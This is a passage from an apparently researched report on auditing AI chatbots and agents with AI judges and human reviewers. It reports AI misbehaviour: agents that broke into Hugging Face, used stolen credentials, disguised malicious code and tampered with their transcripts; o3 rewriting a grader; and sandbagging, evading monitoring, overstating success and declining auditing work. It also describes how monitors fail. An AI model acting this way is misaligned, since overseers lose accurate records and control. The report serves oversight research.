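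*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Mock and colleagues, 2026) used branching conversations and found failures that a single question would have missed. The researchers simulated users with different mental-health vulnerabilities and intentions, and the chatbots' scores were stable when they repeated the simulations three times. OpenAI also used long simulated conversations to test its May 2026 update, and safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm.

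However, a simulation may resemble a real user in only some respects. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenager "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked its messages. Each conversation lasted at most 20 exchanges, while a real teenager might talk to a chatbot every night for months.

Giving the chatbot more information about the user closes only part of the gap. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each request, such as the user's income or debts. For highly vulnerable users, the rating from the judge with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, but the judge without it still rated the advice about a point higher. The results were similar whether the researchers chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would mention.

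Simulation therefore seems most useful for harms that professionals can define without asking the user. A chatbot that ignores a teenager's signs of suicide risk has failed, even if the teenager didn't mind. Simulation is much less useful for finding out whether a customer felt humiliated, because a simulated customer's complaint is a guess about how a real customer would feel.

### Scoring models compared with people

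Several recent studies compared scoring models with human raters. Besides the work by Mock and colleagues and the clinical framework, two of them concern mental health. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a judge on simulated conversations about suicide, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) used dialogues between a client and an AI counsellor. Outside mental health, *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge of replies from AI models that process audio, and *UDHRBench* (2026) checked four judges on human-rights violations. The studies use different statistics, so their agreement figures cannot be ranked against each other.

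| Study | Sample | Agreement between judge and people | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | 30 conversations, each rated by three clinicians | 91% with the clinicians' majority; 0.66 (Krippendorff's alpha) where both rated the reply | Not reported |
| Bentley and colleagues | 450 ratings by the judge, compared with clinicians' | Reliability of 0.76, almost the same as among clinicians | Judge saw high potential for harm where a clinician saw best practice |
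| *A clinically validated framework* | 488 ratings by 27 clinicians | Correlation of 0.49, against 0.41 between two people | Not reported |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 dialogues, two raters | 78% to 87% | False alarms on the mildest cases |
| *SARSteer* | 500 replies | 91% | 43 false alarms, three misses |
| *UDHRBench* | Replies that people had labelled for violations | Fairly high, but different for each judge | Misses for three judges, false alarms for one |

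High agreement can be misleading. In most of Mock and colleagues' comparisons, the judge and the clinicians were deciding whether a criterion applied to the conversation, and usually it didn't. Both rated the quality of the chatbot's response in only 58 of the 612 comparisons with a clear majority. The 0.66 figure comes from those 58 and is a much better guide than the 91% to how the judge handles difficult replies.

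AI judges err in different directions, so auditors cannot correct their scores with a general rule. In SARSteer, the judge labelled 45% of the replies unsafe, while people labelled only 37% unsafe. The judge had flagged some harmless replies because of their topic. In UDHRBench, one judge missed between 5 and 20 times as many violations as it wrongly flagged, depending on its instructions. An auditor who assumed that AI judges are always overcautious would find that judge's low count reassuring.

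Separate results for each kind of case are more informative than one overall figure. Bentley and colleagues' judge agreed with clinicians better when the user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it than when the risk was lower or the user disclosed less, although the samples were small. This finding and Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results on violence and financial advice suggest that scoring models are most reliable when the harm is overt. A judge that does well on a sample of easy cases may therefore do badly on the cases where auditors most need help.

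### When the experts disagree

These comparisons treat human labels as the correct answer, but experts often disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) suggests how many people this could affect. OpenAI estimated that in a typical week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap. At 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI had reported that spring, 0.15% is 750,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them could change the estimates a lot.

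Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how many responses they rated desirable, which OpenAI did not report. If two clinicians each approved 80% of responses at random, they would still agree 68% of the time.

OpenAI's automated evaluations rated 92% of the new model's responses in difficult mental-health conversations as complying with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to score it, so the increase shows that the model learned to follow them. It would not reassure clinicians who disagree with the guidelines.

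*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages, using the same instructions and five-point scales. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about ADHD.

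Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points, so the disagreement was not random. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a warm reply 5 because it keeps a frightened person talking, and another gives it 1 because it doesn't mention a crisis line. The average of 3 suggests that the reply is mediocre, which neither psychiatrist thinks.

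Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor more raters can resolve such disagreement. That may be too pessimistic. After Mock and colleagues' clinicians spent 11 rounds refining their criteria, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.55, but it seems considerably better than in Jafari and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures and tasks. Clinicians with different approaches can apparently agree on a working rule, such as always asking about intent after self-harm, without agreeing on what good care is. An audit that uses such a rule should make clear that the clinicians chose it and record who objected.

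### How a majority vote erases a minority's judgement

Auditors usually settle disagreements by majority vote. This works well when errors are random, but it can fail completely when one group of raters recognises something the others don't.

Suppose the electricity company hires readers to judge whether its chatbot demeans customers, and a tenth of them speak English as a second language. All of these readers find it demeaning when the chatbot repeats a question in ever simpler words, but only a tenth of the other readers do. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a randomly chosen reader flags such a conversation is:

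(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, or 19%

If five randomly chosen readers vote on each conversation and the majority decides, the company would count only about 5% of these conversations as demeaning. It would record the other 95% as harmless, even though every second-language reader objects to them.

Hiring more readers makes the result worse. With 15 readers per conversation, a majority would flag only about 0.3% of these conversations, because larger panels reduce the random variation that was the only reason the minority won any votes. A scoring model trained on these labels would also miss the harm, yet it would look highly accurate when the company checked it against the same labels.

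The solution is to report the groups separately. The company would then see that 100% of second-language readers objected, compared with 10% of the others, and could investigate. It should deliberately recruit enough readers from the smaller group to make this comparison, as Suvarna and colleagues did.

Choosing the groups is harder, because the subject of a case doesn't always show which groups will rate it differently. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women and non-White raters gave higher harm scores than men and White raters. The gap between White and non-White raters was small, but it barely changed when the researchers removed 200 images depicting race or nationality.

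*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes another remedy. It models the rules that different groups seem to follow when they label content as unsafe, and suggests adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's. This would help with harms that the majority misses. But the added rules can only make content look more unsafe, so they can't correct the opposite error, in which outsiders object to content the group finds harmless. In ModelCitizens, that error was more common for most groups.

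Auditors also shouldn't assume that the minority is always right. A small group of readers might have misunderstood the instructions or share a grievance against the company. Separate results show that the groups disagree, but not which one is right. The auditors can then ask the readers for their reasons.

### What users find that companies don't test

Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed ten self-audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had published for their language models. The self-audits contained 23 evaluations related to bias and discrimination. To varying extents, 17 of these evaluations assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from explicit hate speech. The self-audits largely left out ordinary uses in education, creative writing and public policy.

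One benchmark in these audits includes a question about which of two students, Nancy or Donald, is bad at maths. The text gives no indication, so the correct answer is "unknown". But a teacher is more likely to ask for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. When researchers did this, a model wrote about John, the star of his Spanish class, and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico and was struggling. A scoring model that reads one story at a time would not flag this one. The harm becomes clear only across many stories, in which models disproportionately gave Latino names to the struggling students.

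The reviewed audits cover models up to about early 2024, and some developers have broadened their testing since then. For example, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

User-led audits can fill some of the remaining gaps. *WeAudit* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a website where users compare the pictures that an image generator makes from two prompts, report possible harms and discuss each other's reports. In a three-week study, 45 university students submitted 164 reports. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports compared different prompts in this way. Ten people who evaluate generative AI for companies then reviewed the results. They particularly valued the explanations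 of why a picture was harmful and to whom, which ordinary ratings don't provide.

The reports covered some harms much better than others. Of the tags that students used to name an affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, while some combinations, such as disability and education, did not appear at all. The website showed users which topics others had neglected, which prompted some to explore new ones, but large gaps remained. Students who viewed more sample reports also reported more harms for each prompt they tried, but they often submitted close variations on the samples.

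Who takes part also limits what an audit can find. Deng and colleagues recruited students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untested tool, so the people with the most relevant experience may have been missing. Participation fell once it became voluntary, and only 17 of the 45 students commented in the online discussion. An open website would probably attract people with free time and strong opinions about AI, so the number of reports about a harm is a poor measure of how common the harm is.

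Reports also need checking. Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowdworkers whether they could understand why each reporter considered the output harmful, and on average about 80% could. For a few reports, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that few of the crowdworkers belonged to the same groups as these reporters. If so, the check had the same majority-vote problem that user-led audits are supposed to avoid.

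Image generators produce different pictures each time, so even a report that everyone understands may describe a chance difference between two small sets. An auditor could run both prompts several hundred times to see whether the difference in quality persists, then ask people from the affected group whether it matters to them. Software can do most of the first step, and *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) tests AI agents that also help users write scenarios and reports.

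## Dividing the work between human auditors and AI agents

In WeAudit, people did all the auditing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* breaks a similar user-led audit into six tasks and sets out how far an AI agent should take part in each. Eunkyu Park and colleagues call the result Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, or HAAC. They drew on earlier research and 15 meetings over four months with three people who audit AI systems for online shopping.

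### Automated, assisted or reserved

A task is automated if an agent does it and nobody has to review each result. It is assisted if an agent suggests or drafts something and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. It is reserved if a person does it without an agent's help. The table shows how HAAC divides an audit of a shopping chatbot.

| Task | How it works | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to test | An agent suggests three test messages, and the auditor sends, edits or ignores them | Assisted |
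| Read the chatbot's replies and decide what to do next | The auditor works alone | Reserved |
| Identify failures | An agent called the Detector flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them | Assisted |
| Write the report | An agent drafts it, and the auditor edits and submits it | Assisted |
| Group the findings of many audits | An agent sorts them by type of attack, failure and product | Automated |
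| Decide which findings matter | Staff responsible for the chatbot work alone | Reserved |

Park and colleagues accept that other divisions are possible. Auditors dividing up a different audit can ask how serious an error would be, how easily someone could check the work, and how much context the task needs.

Some errors do far more harm than others. A pointless test message for the electricity company's chatbot wastes a few cents, but somebody could die if an agent wrongly dismisses a report that the chatbot told a ventilator user not to prepare for a power cut. An agent can therefore write most of the test messages unsupervised, but a person should look at every report of such dangerous advice.

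Ease of checking matters partly because agents do better work when they can tell whether they are succeeding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that AI companies use internally. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, these agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgement. Easy checking also lets a person catch the agent's remaining errors. Some work is only partly easy to check. For example, a reviewer can quickly confirm the harms that an agent flagged, but not that it found them all.

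The transcript often lacks context. Suppose the electricity company wrongly cut off 300 households last winter. Its staff would know why a customer found a casual mention of disconnection threatening, but an agent reading the conversation would not. The company could tell the agent about the disconnections, but only if someone realised in advance that they were relevant.

A task can seem suited to an agent on these considerations and still cause problems later. Drafting a report, for example, needs little context beyond the transcript, and an auditor who has just read the conversation can easily check the draft. But the HAAC experiment suggests that many people don't do the checking.

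### An experiment with 71 student auditors

In February 2026, 71 students on a university course each audited the shopping chatbot twice, once with the agents and once without, for 12 minutes each time. About half used the agents first. Most students had never tried to make an AI system fail. They chose their own products and which kinds of failure to look for, such as dangerous recommendations, invented specifications or ignored budgets, and tried to find as many failures as they could.

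| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attacks with a severity rating of "high" or "critical" | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

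The overall success rate more than tripled. It rose for 30 students and fell for six, while the other 35 had no success either way. Individual students also searched more broadly, but the small rise in types of failure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

As a group, the students had already tried every attack strategy and type of failure without the agents. With the agents, more students tried each strategy, and the median rose from 10 students per strategy to 21.5. This suggests that the agents would add more breadth to an audit done by two or three people than to one done by a large crowd.

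The suggestions had mixed effects on the students' own ideas. In the session with agents, 33 students sent only suggested messages, 21 sent only their own, and 17 sent both. Afterwards, 24 said the suggestions had helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, but six said they were drawn towards the kind of attack the agent proposed. One of the six had started writing messages in the agent's style. If many auditors use the same agent, their tests could become more alike over time, a possibility Park and colleagues leave for future research.

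### Better attacks or more lenient verdicts?

An attack counted as successful if the student finally judged it so, and no independent expert checked. In the session with agents, students made this judgement after seeing the Detector's assessment and often a draft report. Some of the rise may therefore have come from students becoming more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

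Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the session with agents, compared with 4.4% in the session without. The students may have learned from the suggestions they saw, or the Detector may have influenced their verdicts. Students who chose to write their own messages may also have been better at it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because all the agents were available together. Giving some students only the suggestions, and others only the Detector, would have helped.

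The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, but students counted only 51 attacks as successful. By the students' count, at most 19% of its flags were correct, though if the Detector was right, the students overlooked most of the chatbot's failures. Some students complained that it flagged safe conversations, while others said it caught problems they would have missed.

Even so, the students' category of failure matched the Detector's in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges, and their severity rating matched in 222. So in at least 213 exchanges, the categories matched even though the student did not count the attack as successful. Students may have used the category to describe the failure they were trying to provoke, or they may have left the field unchanged.

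Agreement this high suggests deference, although students might have chosen many of the same categories on their own. Park and colleagues could estimate how many by running the Detector on the 248 exchanges from the other session, where students chose categories without seeing its output. If agreement there were much lower than 96%, deference would be the likely explanation.

The evidence of deference is stronger for the reports. The agent drafted 160 reports, and students submitted 150 of them without changing a word. One student said that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". However, students had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible, so editing took time away from searching. Professionals who have a week and put their names on the report might edit more.

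Park and colleagues distinguish AI help that gives people something to reason about from help that does the reasoning for them. More than half of the students wrote at least some of their own test messages despite the suggestions, but hardly any revised a finished report. This fits the distinction, although the tasks also differ in how much people enjoy them.

Accepting the Detector's categories also affects the one task that HAAC automates, which is grouping findings by type of failure. The agent that does this relies on categories that largely match the Detector's, so a chart of the most common failures could mostly reflect the Detector's tendencies, even though a person approved each entry. HAAC shows both judgements where the auditor and the Detector disagree, but this is useful only if the auditor formed their own judgement.

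An earlier tool, AdaTest++, used AI to suggest tests and left the verdicts to people. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), six employees of a technology company each used it for half an hour to audit either a program that labels the sentiment of text or a question-answering bot. The AI generated 80% of the failing tests they found in the sentiment program and 64% of those they found in the bot. Users could mark a result "Not sure", which often revealed that nobody had defined the correct answer. But two users who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the tests it passed, which made their suspicion look better supported than it was.

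### What four practitioners asked for

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online commerce. Each tried the tool, read records from the student audits and explored a dashboard that summarised them.

The practitioners wanted to know what had failed, what the audit had covered and who had taken part. They disagreed about which failures to look at first. One would escalate any privacy, fairness or policy problem, however rare, another began with the most frequent failures, and a third put severity before frequency. Their priorities depended on their roles and on the organisation's rules, which supports leaving the choice of priorities to people.

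They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after the developers had tried to fix the problem. That requires the full sequence of messages, the context, and the reason for calling the result a failure, so an ordinary written report is not enough.

Finally, the practitioners wanted to check the auditing agents themselves. They asked when the agent's attack strategies had last been updated, why it suggested particular messages, and how to make its suggestions more varied. One practitioner said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Because a change in these agents can alter an audit's results, Park and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the target and of every auditing agent, along with what each agent wrote and what the auditor changed. The evidence is limited to four interviews in one industry, but an auditor could adopt this recommendation with little effort.

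### Reviewing about 1,300 transcripts in six days

The student audits were small enough for someone to reread every conversation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and methods.

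The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 novels. Reading them at a novel a day would take 27 years. The reviewers had six days on site, over three visits.

The reviewers gave most of the transcript reading to analysis agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents often directed further agents, and together they produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers had too little time to read. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The reviewers also ran 12 searches for particular behaviours across all the transcripts, but they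 didn't have time to take in much of the final results for three of them.

Some of the agents' errors were basic. While preparing a chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception failed to detect that some of the agents under review had tampered with their own transcripts. A later search found tampering in 96 transcripts but still missed several cases.

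More subtly, the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers had another analysis agent look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the attacking agents coordinated their work.

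METR worries that this tendency made its account too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. It also suspects that the analysis agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. So readers can't correct the account by assuming that everything was worse than it says.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under review, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

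### How the reviewers checked the analysis

The reviewers tried to check the most important claims by hand, and asked the analysis agents to give evidence for their arguments. The reviewers also read many of the messages and parts of transcripts, including a few chosen at random. These spot checks were slow because a short excerpt often made no sense without the surrounding events, and the agents' explanations could be just as hard to follow.

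A simple check was probably their most useful. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, they took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later found six with a more thorough search. Even by that count, most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts they had been analysing.

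OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The reviewers repeated the check with 100 new messages, and the analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and, in METR's view, another six to the right agent. METR concludes that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the messages. One miss in a sample of 100 supports a lower limit of about 95%, so "well over" is a little strong, though coverage clearly improved.

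The fuller set of transcripts considerably changed the reviewers' understanding of the incident. Greenblatt says they learned about several of the incident's most important parts only on the third visit, and didn't properly understand many of these until the last day of that visit. Better analysis of the original 285 transcripts could not have made up for the missing ones.

They also checked the times of events. Most records lacked times, so the analysis agents estimated them from clues in the transcripts. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions for comparison, and the estimates were within a few minutes. Both checks worked well because a person could define what a correct answer would look like. There is no comparable check for a summary of an agent's motives.

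METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. That is hard to dispute, given the amount of text and only three reviewers. However, the time limit was a choice, and a larger team with several months could have read far more of the key transcripts itself.

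Albergotti concludes from the episode that using AI to monitor AI currently falls short. Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping to explain them, though one investigation can't establish such a trend. The reviewers did work out the main events and much of the agents' reasoning, so the case is better evidence against unsupervised AI analysis than against AI analysis in general.

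### Safeguards against deferring to AI

The HAAC experiment and METR's review suggest four precautions. Neither compared results with and without any of these precautions, so the argument for most of them is based on the errors they might have prevented.

Auditors can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In HAAC, the auditor already reads each reply before the Detector assesses the conversation, so the software would only need to ask for a verdict at that point. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Park and colleagues, reported that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance. The study concerned AI-assisted decisions in general, so the benefit in audits could be larger or smaller.

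Recording the first judgement also makes deference measurable:

switch rate = judgements changed to match the AI ÷ judgements that first differed from the AI's

Suppose a reviewer of the electricity company's chatbot first disagrees with the scoring model about 40 of 200 conversations, then changes her mind about 30 of them, a switch rate of 75%. The rate doesn't show whether she was right to switch, so a colleague who has seen neither opinion should judge those 30 conversations. If the colleague agrees with the model on 27, the model is probably correcting real oversights. If the colleague agrees with it on only eight, the reviewer is giving up judgements she should have kept.

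Auditors can also require an analysis agent to support every claim with a quotation and its exact place in the transcript. Software can then check that the words are there, which would catch invented quotations. METR's tracing exercise shows that agents can usually find the exact source of a message, but it did not test whether requiring quotations reduces errors. Accurate quotations would not have prevented the charitable account of the malicious code change, because the attacker had described the change as harmless. Asking a second agent for the strongest evidence against the first one's interpretation would help. Someone also has to read the cited passages, and supplying references may not be enough to make people question an agent's conclusions. HAAC's Detector identified the exchange in which each failure occurred, but students still mostly kept its labels.

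Auditors can also use a different model as the analyst. METR had one GPT-5.6 Sol agent analyse the conduct of others, and when another analysis agent took a second look, its account was even more charitable. In the HAAC experiment, Gemini 2.5 models ran the shopping chatbot and the Detector and wrote the suggestions and draft reports, so they may have shared blind spots. Even a model from another company might have learned similar habits from similar training data. A developer may also refuse to let a competitor's model read confidential transcripts. In that case, the auditors should at least use a model that was not involved in the incident.

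Finally, auditors can set aside time to read without AI help. The HAAC results suggest that beginners, at least, will find fewer failures per hour this way. The purpose is to notice things that don't fit the agents' categories, and to form an impression the agents haven't influenced. A reviewer with 40 hours for the electricity company's chatbot might spend the first four reading randomly chosen conversations with all labels and summaries hidden. If she leaves this until the end, she will already know what the agents flagged as important, and she may run out of time.

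## Drawing samples for human review and correcting automated counts

At two minutes each, a reviewer with 40 hours can read 1,200 conversations. Suppose the electricity company has a million transcripts from the past year and wants to know how many contain dangerous advice about electrical equipment, such as telling a customer to reset the meter by hand. The true number, which nobody at the company knows, is 1,000, or 0.1%. A scoring model checks every transcript, with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%. (These figures, and all the company's results below, are invented.)

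The scoring model flags 980 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts and 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 49,950. Only about 2% of the 50,930 flagged transcripts contain a real harm, and one person would need about a year to read them all.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

As the first section showed, precision falls as a harm becomes rarer. The formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × harm rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × harm rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate))]

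The table applies the same scoring model to a million transcripts at four different harm rates.

| Harm rate | Real harms flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,000 | 45,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 49,500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Most of the transcripts are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes while the number of harms falls. Better sensitivity wouldn't solve this, because even if the scoring model caught all 1,000 harms, its precision would still be about 2%. For half of the flagged transcripts to be real harms, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

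The company could have a second scoring model recheck the flagged transcripts. If this model had the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes were unrelated, it would keep 960 of the harms and about 2,500 of the false alarms, raising precision to 28%. But the mistakes are probably related. For example, both models could easily flag a transcript by mistake when a customer quotes a dangerous tip from a website and the chatbot warns against it.

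Precision measured on a test set can also be very misleading. On a set that was half harmful and half harmless, the company's scoring model would have a precision of 95%. It is better to report how often a monitor misses misbehaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for AI monitors tested on 3,010 examples that pair misbehaviour with harmless behaviour.

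### Testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured these error rates for current models. It used MALT, METR's collection of records of AI agents working on two of its benchmarks. In October 2025 METR had people label some of the records for misbehaviour, then tested whether AI auditors could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with the two models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a data set of risky things that agents had done for real users.

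At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. o3 spelled out the plan in its reasoning, which made the cheating easy to recognise.

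The auditors missed some of the harder cases. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports detection rates of 98% for reward hacking, where the auditors failed to catch some subtle cases, and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. The sandbagging figures may not apply to real cases, because most of the examples came from models that had been told to sabotage their work, with those instructions later edited out of their reasoning. A model that sandbags without such instructions might leave different traces.

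Hall and Thompson also found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If the false-positive rate was 5%, roughly 3% to 4% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour. For the electricity company's much rarer harm, there would be about 51 false alarms for every real catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are "extremely useful" for estimating how common it is. That seems right for misbehaviour found in a few per cent of transcripts, provided somebody corrects the count. The electricity company's scoring model flags 5.1% of transcripts, 51 times the true rate of harm, so the uncorrected count would be useless as an estimate.

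Some misbehaviour is common enough to study by having people read every flagged session. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of overstating success in a similar share. One agent deleted a software test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. With a harm rate of 2% and the company's scoring model, 8,600 sessions would produce about 590 flags, 169 of them real. One person could read all 590 in a few weeks, even at ten minutes each.

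Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's original prompt so the two studies would be comparable. An auditor who changes the prompt has to measure the error rates again, because the same model may flag different transcripts with different instructions.

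### Correcting the count with known error rates

If the company knows its scoring model's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for the measured rate to solve for the true rate. The company's measured rate is 5.093%, so the estimate is (5.093 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5) = 0.093 ÷ 93, or 0.1%. This matches the true rate, even though 98% of the flags were wrong.

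The formula gives the correct answer because the company used exactly the right error rates. Suppose the real false-positive rate is 5.1%, but the company still believes it is 5%. The scoring model now flags 51,929 transcripts, and the formula gives (5.193 − 5) ÷ 93, or 0.21%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point has doubled the estimate. If the real false-positive rate is 4.9%, the estimate is slightly below zero.

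No company knows its false-positive rate that precisely. If people label 2,000 harmless transcripts and the scoring model flags 100 of them, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 180,000 labelled transcripts, more than three times as many as the scoring model flagged in total.

Error bars on a corrected rate should include this uncertainty. The usual calculation takes account only of the number of transcripts scanned, and for a million transcripts it gives a measured rate of 5.09%, plus or minus 0.04 points. That range is narrow, but it describes how often the model flags transcripts, whether or not they contain a harm. For the corrected rate, a standard approximation is:

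margin of error = 1.96 × √[m(1 − m) ÷ N + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ n₁ + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀] ÷ (s − f)

Here m is the measured rate, r the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. N is the number of transcripts scanned, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts that people labelled to measure s and f.

With 200 labelled harms and 2,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the margin is about one percentage point, ten times the harm rate. More than 99% of the quantity under the square root comes from the last term, the uncertainty about false positives, so scanning another million transcripts would make almost no difference to the margin.

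False alarms can also make a real trend hard to interpret. Anthropic used an AI classifier to measure how often its models argued their way past a constraint during training. For five models at three stages of training, the classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, with most results close to 2.5%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless episodes would report about 2.5% even if the true rate were 0.5%. Anthropic published examples of the reasoning, so the behaviour does occur, but a flat line at 2.5% could reflect a steady rate of the behaviour or mostly a steady rate of false alarms.

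The Rogan–Gladen correction works better for common harms. The chatbot lectures customers on budgeting in about 3% of payment conversations, so a margin of error of one percentage point would give a range of 2% to 4%, which is rough but usable. For the dangerous advice, the company can get a much more precise estimate by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts. If 38 of 2,000 are real harms, the 50,930 flagged transcripts contain about 970 harms, give or take 300. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would have a margin of about 10,000, because it subtracts one large number from another of almost the same size.

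### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Statisticians introduced it in 2023 to combine a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. It is easiest to illustrate with a common failure, so suppose the company wants to know how often its chatbot leaves a customer's problem unsolved. The true rate is 30%, and the scoring model has the same error rates as before.

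1. The scoring model labels all million transcripts, giving 1 to an unsolved problem and 0 to a solved one. The average is 32.9%.
2. People label a random sample of 500 of these transcripts, without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each of the 500, the company subtracts the model's label from the human one. A false alarm gives −1, a miss gives +1, and agreement gives 0. With 18 false alarms and three misses, the average difference is −15 ÷ 500, or −3%.
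4. The company adds this difference to the model's average: 32.9% − 3% = 29.9%.

As a formula:

estimated rate = average model label over all transcripts + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

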